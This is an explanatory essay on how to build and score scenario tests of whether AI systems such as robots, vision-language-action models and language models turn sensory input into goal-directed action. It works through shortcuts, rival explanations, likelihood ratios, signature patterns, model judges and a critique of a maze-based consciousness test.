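# Testing whether an AI system turns sensory input into goal-directed action: how scenario tests are built and what they can show

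## What a scenario test of perception and action claims to show

A scenario test puts an AI system in a prompted or simulated situation and compares what the system does with an expectation the tester stated beforehand. Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm stands by the door of a simulated kitchen, a mug stands on the counter beside a kettle, and the tester types "fetch the mug". The robot drives to the counter, grips the mug and brings it back. Its developer reports that the robot perceived the kitchen, planned how to reach its goal and acted on the plan.

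Anyone who watched can confirm that the mug arrived, but the developer's report also includes a process claim, which is a claim about how a system produces its behaviour rather than how well it performs. In a kitchen where the mug is always in the same place, a robot could deliver it by replaying one memorised movement. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue or memorised pattern that produces the expected behaviour without the claimed process. Much of the work of designing a scenario test is arranging the situation so that the shortcut and the claimed process lead to different behaviour.

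### The claimed chain

The developer's report describes a sequence from sensory input to a representation of the scene, a goal, a plan and an action. A stage is any claimed step between input and action.

Sensory input is data from a camera, microphone or other sensor, real or simulated, before anyone has described it in words or symbols. The mug robot receives grids of pixel values and readings of its own joint angles. Such input is always partial. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that an image can give evidence of an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and that a reaching arm may hide the object from the camera.

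The scene representation is whatever the system encodes from this input for later use. For a mug, Gao and colleagues list a mask over its pixels, a cloud of points on its visible surface and a short history of frames. The encoding can also consist of learned features that don't correspond to anything a person could name. The goal comes from outside the system, here as typed text, and should determine which parts of the scene matter. A plan is a choice of steps or subgoals, such as driving to the counter, grasping the mug, lifting it and returning.

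The action is the movement itself, and its result has to be confirmed separately. A gripper can close without securing the cup. Gao and colleagues add that a robot told to wash a cup may carry out every motion successfully without it being clear whether the cup is clean. A tester therefore has to score an end state, such as the mug standing upright on the tray, rather than the movement that usually comes before it.

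The chain describes what the developer believes happens. The machinery may have no matching parts. Engineers call the rule that maps what a system receives to what it does its policy, and today the policy is usually a trained network. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot or vehicle movements. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) sets out the standard formulation for VLAs. At each step t the policy π, with trained parameters θ, receives an observation o (camera frames, sometimes with the robot's joint readings) and an instruction l, and returns an action a, a list of numbers that set joint velocities or work the gripper:

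a_t = π_θ(o_t, l)

No term in this formula stands for a scene representation or a plan. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) contrasts conventional robots, which keep perception, planning and control in separate components, with VLAs, which learn a direct mapping from observations to actions. Gao and colleagues likewise treat explicit prediction and planning as optional. Training may still have produced something inside the network that functions as a plan, but the architecture does not guarantee this, so it would have to be established for the particular network.

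### Why a typed description is not sensory input

Many scenario tests involve no sensor. For example, the tester writes that a mug stands on a counter to the left of a kettle, asks a language model what a robot should do, and receives a sensible list of steps. This tests only part of the chain from sensory input to action, because the model receives a written description instead of sensor data.

When a scenario test describes a mug and a kettle on a counter in words, the person who wrote the description has already done the perceiving. That person recognized a pale shape as a mug, judged that it was one object and not two, and decided that its position relative to the kettle mattered while the pattern of the tiles did not. The model's reply can be evidence that it plans well from words, but it is not evidence of whether the model could pick out the mug in a camera image if the mug were half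 hidden and there were glare on the counter.

A simulator can make the same substitution less visibly. It can give the model a rendered view from a virtual camera or, just as easily, a list of object names and coordinates. Only the rendered view counts as sensory input, because to produce the list the software has already divided the scene into objects and named them. The choice between text, images and a full simulator therefore determines which steps from sensory input to action a test can examine.

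A typed scenario skips the step from image to words, and a case in the survey by Gao and colleagues shows how that step can fail. A robot memory system called ReMEmbR stores what the robot's camera records as written captions, together with the place and time, and searches them when a user asks for something. When a user asked for a soda machine, the robot went to a water fountain because a caption had recorded the fountain as a "silver machine". The choice of destination was reasonable given that caption, so the fault lay in how the system had put the image into words.

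### Four claims of rising strength

Psychologists have long faced the problem of inferring a hidden property from observed performance. They call the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure construct validity, an idea that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, sorts the evidence for construct validity into types that also apply to the mug test. Such evidence would show that the test covers the whole property, including performance in clutter and poor light, and not only with one mug on a clean counter. It would also show that the score predicts performance in real kitchens, and that it agrees with other tests of perception but not with measures of something unrelated.

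AI researchers often test for a property without first defining it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that definitions of the measured phenomenon were often missing or contested. "Perceives, plans and acts" is similarly loose, so it helps to break it into four claims.

| Claim | Applied to the mug robot | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The mug arrives. | Repeated runs scored against a stated end state, next to the score of a system that does nothing or moves at random |
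| Input dependence | The robot went to the counter because its camera showed the mug there. | Runs with the images withheld, and runs with only the mug's place changed |
| Goal dependence | The robot brought the mug because the instruction named the mug. | The same scene with a different instruction |
| Stage dependence | A representation of the scene and a plan led to the movement. | Changes to the middle step alone, with the action changing to match |

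Of the four, only success is purely about performance, and even success needs a comparison. Caban cites a study of ten AI agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

To test input dependence, the tester holds the instruction fixed and varies the observation. Changing one part of a scenario while holding the rest fixed is called a perturbation. When the mug moves, the reach has to follow it to its new place. A change in the action is not enough, since a confused system may also behave differently in an unfamiliar picture. The score with the images withheld, called the blind baseline, shows how much of the success did not depend on seeing them.

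When a robot is told to fetch a mug and fetches one, its action may not have depended on the goal it was given. In *LangForce* (2026), researchers trained a VLA on robot demonstrations with the instructions masked, so that the model learned from images alone, and ran it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version that had instructions. The researchers' explanation is that the training and test scenes were so alike that the scene alone nearly determined what to do. If a counter holds only one object that a robot has ever been asked to fetch, the words "fetch the mug" add nothing.

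We can calculate how little a success proves under such conditions. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that a benchmark score is always an inference that presupposes some theory of what the capability consists of. One theory it borrows from educational testing suits a chain of stages well, because it treats a task as requiring a set of skills. A test-taker who has all of them succeeds with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. One who lacks any of them succeeds with probability g, by a guess or a shortcut. One success therefore multiplies the odds that the test-taker has all the skills by (1 − s)/g. The model trained without instructions lacks the skill of following them, so its 44.6% success rate can stand in for g. If we assume, generously, that the other model did use its instructions, its 47.8% can stand in for 1 − s. The ratio is about 1.07, which barely changes the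 odds. So the success rate cannot show whether the instructed model used or ignored its instructions. To find out, the tester needs scenes in which following the instruction and following the scene lead to different places.

One of these claims can be true of a system while another is false, so each needs its own evidence. A robot with one stored movement for each instruction would show goal dependence without input dependence, because it would bring the mug or the bowl as asked but never use its camera. Another robot might track the mug accurately but drop it every time. Someone who says that a system turns what it perceives into goal-directed action normally means at least the first three claims.

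Stage dependence is the hardest claim to support, since a direct policy could in principle respond correctly to every moved mug and every changed instruction. It requires mediation, meaning that the earlier step affects the action through the middle step, so changing the middle step changes the action. Some systems let a tester change the middle step directly. Gao and colleagues describe a model called π0.5 that first generates a written subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates movements conditioned on it. A tester can replace the subtask, keep the image and original instruction the same, and check whether the arm carries out the new subtask. If a model produces no written intermediate step, the remaining option is internal intervention, which means changing or blocking part of the model's computation and observing the effect on its behaviour.

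### Who makes these claims, and why

Robotics developers claim in product announcements that their systems can turn perception into action. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes two Google DeepMind models, a vision-language model (VLM) that serves as the robot's high-level controller and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the body. According to Parada, the VLM observes the room, reasons about the steps needed, coordinates with the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. In the accompanying demonstration, a humanoid robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and places it in a green bin on a low shelf. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page for a later model, Google DeepMind makes the broader claim that its models let robots "think, act, and interact with the world around them".

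The commercial reason for such language is generalisation. A robot that replays movements has little commercial value outside the rooms it was trained in, while one that perceives and plans should be able to cope with a new room. Both pages include that promise. A watering can in a bin is evidence that the robot succeeded in that run. Because the system is divided into two models, an outside tester could also alter what the VLM passes to the VLA.

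Developers of driving systems have another motive, safety approval. On an information page for its Alpamayo driving models, updated in August 2026, NVIDIA says that the models produce a written causal explanation of each manoeuvre along with the car's planned path, and that this allows driving decisions to be inspected and audited. It also proposes using the explanations to diagnose whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the generation of the action. That diagnosis requires stage dependence, because if the text played no part in producing the path, engineers could be led to repair the wrong component. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning raised the consistency between reasoning and action by 37% in the first Alpamayo model. This is a useful gain, but two outputs can agree because both derive from the same internal state, and NVIDIA says that the module that generates the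 path works from the reasoning model's internal representation.

Other researchers approach these tests from the study of animals. A crow cannot explain how it solved a puzzle, so comparative psychologists vary the conditions in a controlled way and infer the process from its behaviour. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2025) calls for studying AI agents in the same way, by systematically observing, perturbing and interpreting what they do, instead of recording only outcomes. The Animal-AI Olympics, a testbed from 2019, adapted animal-cognition tasks for artificial agents. Researchers who test animals or machines have to distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on one occasion.

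How researchers word their claims matters most when they assess consciousness or awareness in AI, because people who attribute consciousness to a system may also trust it more or grant it moral status.

### Awareness as a thing to test

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose evaluating awareness instead of consciousness. They define awareness as a system's abilities to process, store, retrieve and use information in the service of goal-directed action. This definition leaves open whether the system experiences anything. It also allows for degrees of awareness, whereas people tend to treat consciousness as either present or absent.

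They set four requirements for any evaluation of awareness. It must account for the system's domain, since a swarm of delivery robots and a language model face different demands, just as a crow and an octopus do. It must measure several dimensions rather than give one overall score. They provisionally list awareness of space, time, the system's own processing, the actions its surroundings permit, and the state of its own body. The evaluation must work at any scale, because testing single drones can miss what the swarm does together. It must also predict performance on particular tasks while generalising to abilities, so that results from different systems can be compared.

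The last requirement matters most. Meertens and colleagues define an ability as reliable and non-coincidental success across varied conditions, so testing for one requires a battery of tasks, and a memorised trick does not count. A thermostat fails this standard because, although it responds to temperature and in a thin sense serves a goal, it cannot adapt that response, extend it to new conditions or combine it with information from other sources. The mug robot in the opening example has so far shown no more than the thermostat, since it has made only one delivery in one kitchen. To show that the robot stores information, a tester would also have to hide the mug before giving the instruction.

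More awareness in this sense does not always mean a better score. In a study of a robot swarm that moved boxes, Lee and colleagues varied whether the robots knew a box's exact location or only its quadrant, and whether they could diagnose faults or only detect them. The swarm with the most information about both boxes and faults was not the most efficient. An evaluator who used performance alone to judge which swarm had the most information would therefore have been wrong.

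The proposal's definition includes internal operations such as processing and storing, but its evidence is mainly behaviour. Meertens and colleagues acknowledge this tension and defend it as a choice of method, because different systems may achieve the same ability through different mechanisms, and an evaluator who fixed the mechanism in advance would unfairly exclude some of them. The defence is sound for comparing a swarm with a gripper. But relying on behaviour also means that a good awareness profile can support input dependence and goal dependence over a wide range of conditions without settling stage dependence. A developer who wants to say that the robot used a plan to fetch the mug therefore needs another kind of evidence.

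## Turning the claim into predictions and a scoring rule

A tester who runs the system first and interprets the result afterwards can make almost any behaviour fit the developer's claim. To avoid this, the tester should write down what each explanation predicts, and how to score the outcome, before the first scored run. The work goes in this order:

1. Write the process claim in one sentence that names the input, the action and the link between them. "The robot understands the kitchen" predicts nothing in particular. "The robot goes to the counter because its camera shows the mug there" does.
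2. List the rival explanations. A rival explanation is a different process that would also produce the expected behaviour in a given scenario. Good places to look are whatever stayed constant during training and whatever information the simulator passes to the system.
3. For each scenario, write what the system would do if the claim were true and what it would do under each rival.
4. Keep the scenarios in which the predictions differ. If a rival agrees with the claim in all of them, build another scenario.
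5. Fix the scoring rule: what to measure, what counts as a pass, how many runs to make, and what to do with runs that crash or produce unusable output.

A scenario in which all the explanations predict the same behavior can still be used to check that the system can do the task, but success there is not evidence for the claim.

Before all this, the tester has to explore the system informally, because someone who has never watched it will miss rival explanations. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a workflow that starts with the analyst probing a trained agent in a simulator to find out which questions to ask. The exploratory runs should stay out of the final score, since they helped the tester choose the scenarios.

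### An invented example: the warehouse cart

In an invented case, a cart drives itself down a simulated warehouse aisle 30 metres long and should stop if a box blocks the way. In every training run the box stood at the 12-metre mark. The developer claims that the cart stops because its camera shows the box.

There are at least two rival explanations. The cart may have learned to count its wheel turns and stop near the 12-metre mark regardless of what is there. Or it may ignore its camera and react to the alert this simulator sends whenever the cart comes within three metres of an object.

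The tester scores a run with a box as a pass if the cart stops between half a metre and two metres short of the box. When the aisle is empty, the cart passes if it reaches the far end without stopping.

| Scenario | The cart sees the box | The cart memorised the spot | The cart reacts to the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the usual place, 12 m | Stops just short of 12 m | Stops just short of 12 m | Stops just short of 12 m |
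| Box moved to 21 m | Stops just short of 21 m | Stops just short of 12 m | Stops just short of 21 m |
| No box | Drives to the end | Stops just short of 12 m | Drives to the end |
| Box moved to 21 m, message switched off | Stops just short of 21 m | Stops just short of 12 m | Hits the box |

With the box in the usual place, all three explanations predict the same stop. Moving or removing the box shows whether the system has memorised where to stop. Neither change separates seeing the box from reacting to the simulator's message, because the message changes with the box. A tester who ran only those scenarios could conclude that the system had used the camera when it had only reacted to the message. The table shows this gap, and the tester can close it by adding the scenario with the message switched off.

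### How much one run is worth

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of one explanation against another:

LR = P(result | the cart sees the box) / P(result | the rival is true)

Suppose that a cart does what its true explanation predicts in 95% of runs, and that a cart whose explanation predicts a fail passes by accident in 5%. A pass then has these ratios:

| Scenario in which the cart passes | Seeing against memory | Seeing against message |
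|---|---|---|
| Box in the usual place | 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 |
| Box moved | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 |
| No box | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 |
| Box moved, message off | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 |

If the three explanations start out equally probable, each still has a probability of one third after a hundred passes with the box in its usual place. A single pass with the box moved lowers the probability of the memorised-spot explanation to under 3% and leaves seeing and the message at just under 49% each. If the cart then also passes with the message off, the probability of seeing rises to about 95%.

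Any real test needs more than one run of each kind. Say the tester makes ten runs with the box moved and the message off, and the cart passes nine. The share of passes is 90%, but ten runs pin down the true rate only loosely. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of passes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. With 90 passes in 100 runs, it would narrow to between 83% and 94%. Ten runs are far too few to certify the cart as safe, but they are enough to reject both rival explanations as described, since each predicted a pass rate of about 5%, well below the interval.

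Multiplying the ratios for the same ten runs, nine passes and one fail, gives a ratio of 19⁸, or about 17 billion to one, in favour of seeing over memory. This figure isn't credible, because it depends on the runs being independent, and ten runs with the same lighting and random seed are closer to one run repeated. The calculation also compares only the explanations on the list. The cart might be stopping for any dark patch on the floor, in which case it would pass every scenario in the table. The tester would have to lay a dark mat in the aisle to test that possibility.

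### Where the probabilities come from

The 95% and 5% in the cart example are guesses. Déletang and colleagues show how to replace such guesses with measurements by training reference agents known to work in different ways.

In one of their experiments, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the end of the left or right arm. The floor is either grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A in mazes where each floor type always went with the same pill position, and agent B in mazes with all four combinations. In mazes that kept the link, both agents found the pill in about 99% of runs. The researchers then randomized the pill's position. Agent B still reached it in 99.6% of runs, while agent A's rate fell to 54% with the pill on the left and 47% with it on the right. When they randomized the floor type instead, agent A followed the floor about 99% of the time, and agent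 B did so no more often than chance.

Agent A still succeeded about half the time, which shows how the choice of scenarios affects the strength of the evidence. Random switching left the floor and the pill in agreement in roughly half the runs, and agent A was bound to succeed in those. When all the runs are counted, one success favours "goes to the pill" over "follows the floor" by only about 2 to 1. If the researchers had counted only the runs in which the floor and the pill disagreed, agent A would almost never have succeeded, and the ratio would have been closer to 100 to 1.

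They used reference agents more directly in a second maze, where an unknown agent chose between a red and a green pill. They trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, counted what each did, and used the counts as likelihoods. After one red choice, the probability that the unknown agent preferred red rose from 50% to 99.6%. For the warehouse cart, a tester could train one cart with the box always at 12 metres, one with the box in random places and no message, and one with the message but a blank camera, then run all three through every scenario. The method's weakness is that the cart under test may resemble none of these three. Déletang and colleagues accept this limit and say that without a suitable reference population, an analyst can't make meaningful claims about what a particular agent would have done.

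A third experiment shows that a pass and a fail in the same scenario can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Two agents, one blue and one red, step left or right at the same moment. One leads, and the other copies it except for a random step 10% of the time. Watching them doesn't reveal which is which, so the researchers forced the red agent to step left. If the blue agent also went left, the probability that blue was the leader fell from 50% to 36%. If blue went right, it rose to 82%. A match is weak evidence that blue is the copier because a leader would go left half the time anyway, but a mismatch is stronger evidence that blue is the leader because a copier seldom fails to match. Similarly, if a system can only turn left or right, a rival can pass half the time by luck. The cart can stop anywhere along 30 metres of aisle, so it would rarely stop at the right place by accident.

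### What to count as the expected behaviour

The cart's score depends on where the cart ends up. Final success is the easiest measure to define and the least open to dispute, and a safety regulator may care about little else. But it doesn't distinguish between failures with different causes, so a robot that tracks the mug and then drops it scores no better than one that reaches for the wrong place.

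Testers can instead compare the system with a reference policy, such as a skilled driver's actions or, in grid worlds, the shortest path to the goal. This gives a score at every moment instead of one at the end, but it penalises a system for finding a different solution that works just as well. When the reference is human performance, the tester has to decide which differences are improvements. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents through ten psychology experiments in a web browser and scored accuracy as Φ((x − μ)/σ), where x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ converts the difference into a value between 0 and 1. An agent that matches the average person scores 0.5, and a more accurate one scores higher. The score excludes preferences, such as whom to save in a moral dilemma, because having more extreme preferences than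 people does not make an agent better.

A set of acceptable actions is less strict. The tester might allow the cart to stop, or to slow down and steer around the box where the aisle is wide enough, provided it never touches anything. The tester has to complete the list before the runs begin, because otherwise testers tend to add actions until it includes whatever the cart did.

The tester can also score the system's first commitment to a target, such as where the cart starts to brake or which object an arm first moves towards, as some tests with relocated objects do. This separates the choice of target from the skill of execution. It can also reveal mixed processes. Suppose the cart brakes at 11 metres in an aisle with the box at 21, speeds up again and stops correctly. A score based only on the final stop would count this as a clean pass, but the early braking would show that the old position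 still had some influence. The rule needs a threshold, such as the first moment at which speed drops by a third, so that two people reading the same log agree on when the cart committed.

Recording more behaviour doesn't help to choose between explanations that all predict the same behaviour. Déletang and colleagues had two agents, one with internal memory and one without, walk down a wide corridor after seeing a cue that told them which way to turn at the end. Both turned correctly in at least 97% of runs, and both had moved to the correct side of the corridor by the midpoint, so neither measure could distinguish them. The agent without memory kept to the wall on the side where it had to turn, using its position as a reminder. The researchers then pushed each agent across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still turned correctly in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory did so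 in 11% of runs with one cue and under 1% with the other.

### Signature patterns

A signature is a pattern of results across conditions, including errors, that one process would produce and its rivals would not. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend looking for signatures instead of concentrating on success. The idea comes from research on people and animals.

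In visual search, the classic case, a person looks for one target among a varying number of distractors. If the target differs in a single feature, as with a red digit among blue ones, people find it equally fast however many distractors there are, which psychologists call pop-out. If only a combination of features identifies the target, as with a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s, the search takes longer with each added item. The usual explanation is that people have to inspect the items one after another.

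Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018), in *Psychlab*, adapted this experiment for artificial agents. They were dissatisfied with complex game worlds as tests because an agent could do well by several strategies, which made it unclear which abilities it had acquired. So they built a simulated laboratory in which the agent stands before a virtual monitor and answers by turning its gaze to the target. After training, an agent called UNREAL found the targets almost perfectly, as did the human participant, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. The human's reaction time rose with the number of items when the target was defined by a combination of features, but UNREAL's stayed flat in every condition, as one would expect from its convolutional network, which applies the same filters to the whole image at once. The human data came from a single expert observer who was also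 one of the researchers, although the pattern matched a large earlier literature.

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) adapted visual search for vision-language models. They measured accuracy because these models have no reaction time comparable to a person's, and they showed each image only briefly to their 90 human participants. They divided the image into four quadrants and asked which one held the target, so random guessing would score 25%. In one task, the target was a larger circle among up to 49 others, with a small, medium or large difference in size. In another, it was a 2 among up to 99 copies of the digit 5, or the reverse. Accuracy should stay high as distractors are added if the target pops out, but fall if the model is limited in how it combines features.

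The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, next to those for people. GPT-4o's accuracy in the last two rows is an average over the four quadrants.

| How the target differs | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o: correlation of accuracy with number of distractors | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger circle | 83% | −0.028 (not significant) | 96% |
| Moderately larger circle | 72% | −0.102 | 88% |
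| Slightly larger circle | 43% | −0.177 | 59% |
| Digit of a different colour | 85% | 0.017 (not significant) | 98% |
| Digit of a different shape only | about 56% | −0.267 | 64% |
| Digit with a unique pairing of shape and colour | about 41% | −0.244 | 69% |

GPT-4o showed both parts of the predicted pattern but didn't fully match people. People did slightly better with colour and shape together than with shape alone, while GPT-4o did clearly worse with the two together.

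A third task used shaded discs that looked like spheres, all lit from the same direction except one, which was lit from the opposite side. People tend to assume that light comes from above, and they find a sphere lit from below especially quickly. GPT-4o was right in 73% of trials when the odd sphere was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above, compared with 91% and 81% for people. There was no pop-out, but the shared bias is hard to explain by general competence, which gives no reason to favour one direction of light. Burden and colleagues suggest that the model absorbed the regularity from photographs in its training data.

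The other models' results show why the scoring rule needs care. Llama 3.2 90B had a flat line in the colour search but found only 55% of the targets, so the flat line alone would have been misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 68%, and its correlation of −0.065 was statistically significant but much weaker than its −0.219 for pairings of shape and colour. Claude would lack pop-out under a rule based on significance, but might come close to it under a rule based on effect size. With thousands of images, even trivial slopes become significant, so the tester should set a minimum effect size in advance.

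Unusable answers also need a scoring rule. When the researchers asked for exact coordinates instead of a quadrant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give any in 39% of trials with slightly larger circles. They scored each refusal as the greatest possible error in the image, 566 pixels. Llama often named points outside the image, most often for the largest circles (53% of trials), so its error was unexpectedly high in what should have been the easiest condition. A different rule for such answers would have changed the results considerably.

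The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved almost like a system that had memorised one spot. In the hardest digit search, it chose the bottom-right quadrant 96% of the time. It found 99% of the targets there and at most 5% of those in any other quadrant. If the researchers had always placed the target at the bottom right, the model would have looked nearly perfect.

Even a clear signature can have more than one explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy could fall in crowded images because it inspects items one by one, or because a noisy detector judges all the items at once and every added distractor is another chance of a false match. Burden and colleagues more cautiously describe a limit on capacity. Their results rule out a model that picks a quadrant without regard to the image, but they can't show how GPT-4o searches.

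*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) warns that tests designed for people can both overstate and understate the abilities of AI systems. A machine may perceive well without sharing human errors, as UNREAL's flat reaction times suggest. The tester should therefore derive the cart's signature from the process claim rather than from human psychology. A cart that relies on its camera should brake later for a grey box on a grey floor than for a red one, and later still in dim light. A cart that relies on a memorised spot or a simulator message would brake at the same point in all of these conditions.

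Fernandez and colleagues turned signatures into a full scoring rule. For each of their 39 signatures, they fixed a statistical test, an expected direction and a weight in advance. An agent earns 1 for a significant effect in the expected direction, 0.5 for a non-significant effect in that direction, and 0 otherwise. If a session ends too early to test a signature, they leave that signature out of the average, because a missing measurement doesn't show that the effect is absent. The half mark is generous, since an agent responding at random would get the direction right about half the time and score roughly a quarter of the marks. This makes the chance floor they also report, the score of a random agent, an important comparison. Across four models, many sessions never reached the end of the experiment. Those that did reproduced some signatures reliably and others not at all.

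### When a model does the scoring

Fernandez and colleagues could use fixed tests because their agents pressed keys and clicked buttons. When the output is free text or a video, testers often use another AI model to mark it against a written rubric. A model judge is cheap to run and can handle unanticipated answers. But it can also give higher marks for confident wording, change its marks when someone rephrases the rubric, and make the same errors as the system under test. For example, if the judge and the cart's controller both misclassify a shadow as a box, the judge will mark a stop in an empty aisle as correct.

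A trial by Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, illustrates several of these risks. Their subject is evidence about consciousness, and the test used only text, but the scoring method would apply equally to a robot's written plans. They put three tasks to GPT-5.2 Pro, each in five paraphrases, and a judge marked every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for specificity, for acknowledging uncertainty and for coherence. The score for a task is

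r = m − λ√v

where m is the mean over the five paraphrases, v is their variance, and λ sets the penalty for inconsistency. On the task of describing itself consistently, the model had a mean of 0.867 and a variance of 0.01944. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.139. With λ = 0.7 the penalty is 0.098 and the score is 0.769.

The score of 0.769 is less precise than it looks because it depends on very few marks. If the judge used only the three permitted marks, just one set of five scores fits the published mean and variance: two of 1, two of 0.833 and one of 0.667. In that case, the judge took only four half marks off a total of fifteen marks. Restoring one of them to the weakest answer would raise the score to 0.836. The choice of λ matters about as much. Hughes and Nguyen recommend 1.0 for confirmatory work, which would lower the score to 0.728.

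They had also written down four predictions about what would happen when they disturbed the test. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, should make the answers more varied without changing the score much. Shortening the context should make the answers less specific but leave them coherent. The model's description of itself should not change when prompts talk its nature up or down, and the model should not obey an arbitrary instruction to contradict what it had said. None of these predictions held, and three of the results also met the criterion they had set in advance for an inversion, such as a self-description that shifted with the framing of the prompt. One control did pass. Asking the model to play a fully conscious being changed the score by 0.011, within the permitted 0.05.

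Without the perturbations, a reader might have taken the overall score of 0.803 as good evidence of a stable self-model. But the formula gives higher scores to answers that stay the same under rewording, and a well-rehearsed answer does that too. The failed predictions are not firm evidence against the model either, because the trial had only three tasks and GPT-5.2 Pro was its own judge. The same doubtful marks underlie both the high score and much of the evidence against it. Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge the problem and call for judges from other model families and for human raters who do not know which condition they are marking. The cart's tester can avoid this problem by reading the stopping distance from the simulator's log.

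## Building the scenario: text, images and simulators

Once the tester has predictions that differ and a rule for scoring them, they build the situation. Testers use five main formats, from a paragraph of text to a robot in a real room. In most of them, a person or separate software performs some of the steps between sensory input and action.

| Format | What the system has to do | What others do for it | Cost | What the tester controls |
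|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written vignette | Read the goal, choose steps | The writer perceives the scene, and nobody carries out the action | Minutes of writing | Every word, but not what the model assumes about omitted details |
| Text-encoded map | The same, and keep track of positions | The writer finds and names walls, objects and exits | Low, since a program can mark the answers | The exact layout |
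| Still image | Recognise and locate things, then choose | The tester picks the viewpoint and the moment | Low to moderate | The whole picture, one detail at a time |
| Closed-loop simulator | Perceive repeatedly, revise, act | Software often handles steering and gripping | Moderate to high, with many model calls per run | Almost everything, within the limits of the simulated physics |
| Physical trial | Potentially the whole chain | Engineers often supply positioning and resets | Hours of robot time and a supervisor | The least, because light, friction and wear vary |

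### Written vignettes and text maps

In a written vignette, the tester describes a scene and asks what the system would do. This format suits claims about planning from words, because the tester can change one word and leave the rest alone. It doesn't test perception, because the scene is already put into words, or movement, because the system only states an action.

A text-encoded map gives the layout as symbols or a list of positions, so that a program can check every move. *Assessing Consciousness-Related Behaviors in Large Language Models Using the Maze Test* (Pimenta, Schlippe and Schaaff, 2025) uses this format to support a far more ambitious claim than one about route-finding, which makes its test a good one to audit.

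The researchers drew 40 mazes by hand, set six aside as solved examples and scored 12 language models on the other 34. Their published example has ten numbered squares in two rows of five. The text lists the entrance, the exit and each pair of squares with a wall between them. The model must give directions as if walking the route, such as "turn left" and "walk forward to position 7". Each model tried each maze three times, with zero, one and five solved examples. Complete path accuracy is the share of mazes with every step right. Partial path accuracy is the average share of steps a model got right before its first mistake.

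| Model | Complete, no examples | Complete, five examples | Partial, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 20.6% | 52.9% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.7% | 17.6% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.8% |

The best complete score is 52.9% (18 of 34 mazes), with a 95% Wilson interval of about 37% to 69%. This is clearly ahead of the runners-up at 17.6%. But each model attempted each maze only once, so we can't tell how much its score would change on a second attempt.

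The paper's introduction describes showing the models an image of a maze from above, but the experiment gave them text. Pimenta and colleagues explain that in preliminary trials the models had trouble finding entrances, exits and walls in the images, and that text let the researchers study spatial reasoning without that interference. This is a reasonable choice for a study of route-planning. But the trouble with the images was itself a finding about perception, and the score doesn't reflect it, because a model could solve every maze in text without being able to find a wall in a picture.

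The step from routes to consciousness is weaker still. Pimenta and colleagues drew 13 characteristics of consciousness from the theoretical literature and argued that first-person navigation calls on several of them, including a persistent model of oneself. A very short program can do the same task. It searches the ten squares for the shortest route and then turns the route into directions. Number the headings 0 for up, 1 for right, 2 for down and 3 for left, and compute

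turn = (new heading − old heading) mod 4

where 0 means straight on, 1 means right and 3 means left. In the published example the route enters facing up and passes through squares 8, 7, 2 and 1, so the headings are 0, 3, 0, 3 and 0. The formula gives left, right, left, right, exactly as in the researchers' own solution. The program would score 100% on such mazes, and its only "self-model" would be one number between 0 and 3. A language model may work quite differently, but the score can't show that it does.

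Pimenta and colleagues also interpret the gap between partial and complete accuracy as a difficulty in maintaining a consistent self-model. The gap may have a more mundane explanation, because their figures imply that the mistakes come late in the answers. DeepSeek-R1 completed 17.6% of the mazes but averaged 80.5% partial accuracy overall, so its failed answers must have been right for about 76% of their length. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, partial accuracy of 80% on nine-line answers would correspond to complete accuracy of about 66%, not 17.6%.

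The published solution has nine lines, and the eighth is the turn to face the exit. A model that omitted this turn would get the first seven lines right, or 78% of the answer, but fail the maze. The prompt specifies a final sentence for leaving the maze but doesn't mention turning first. The solved examples should have made the turn clear, and other mazes have different routes. Still, the scoring can't rule out an omitted turn as an alternative explanation, so someone would have to check the transcripts.

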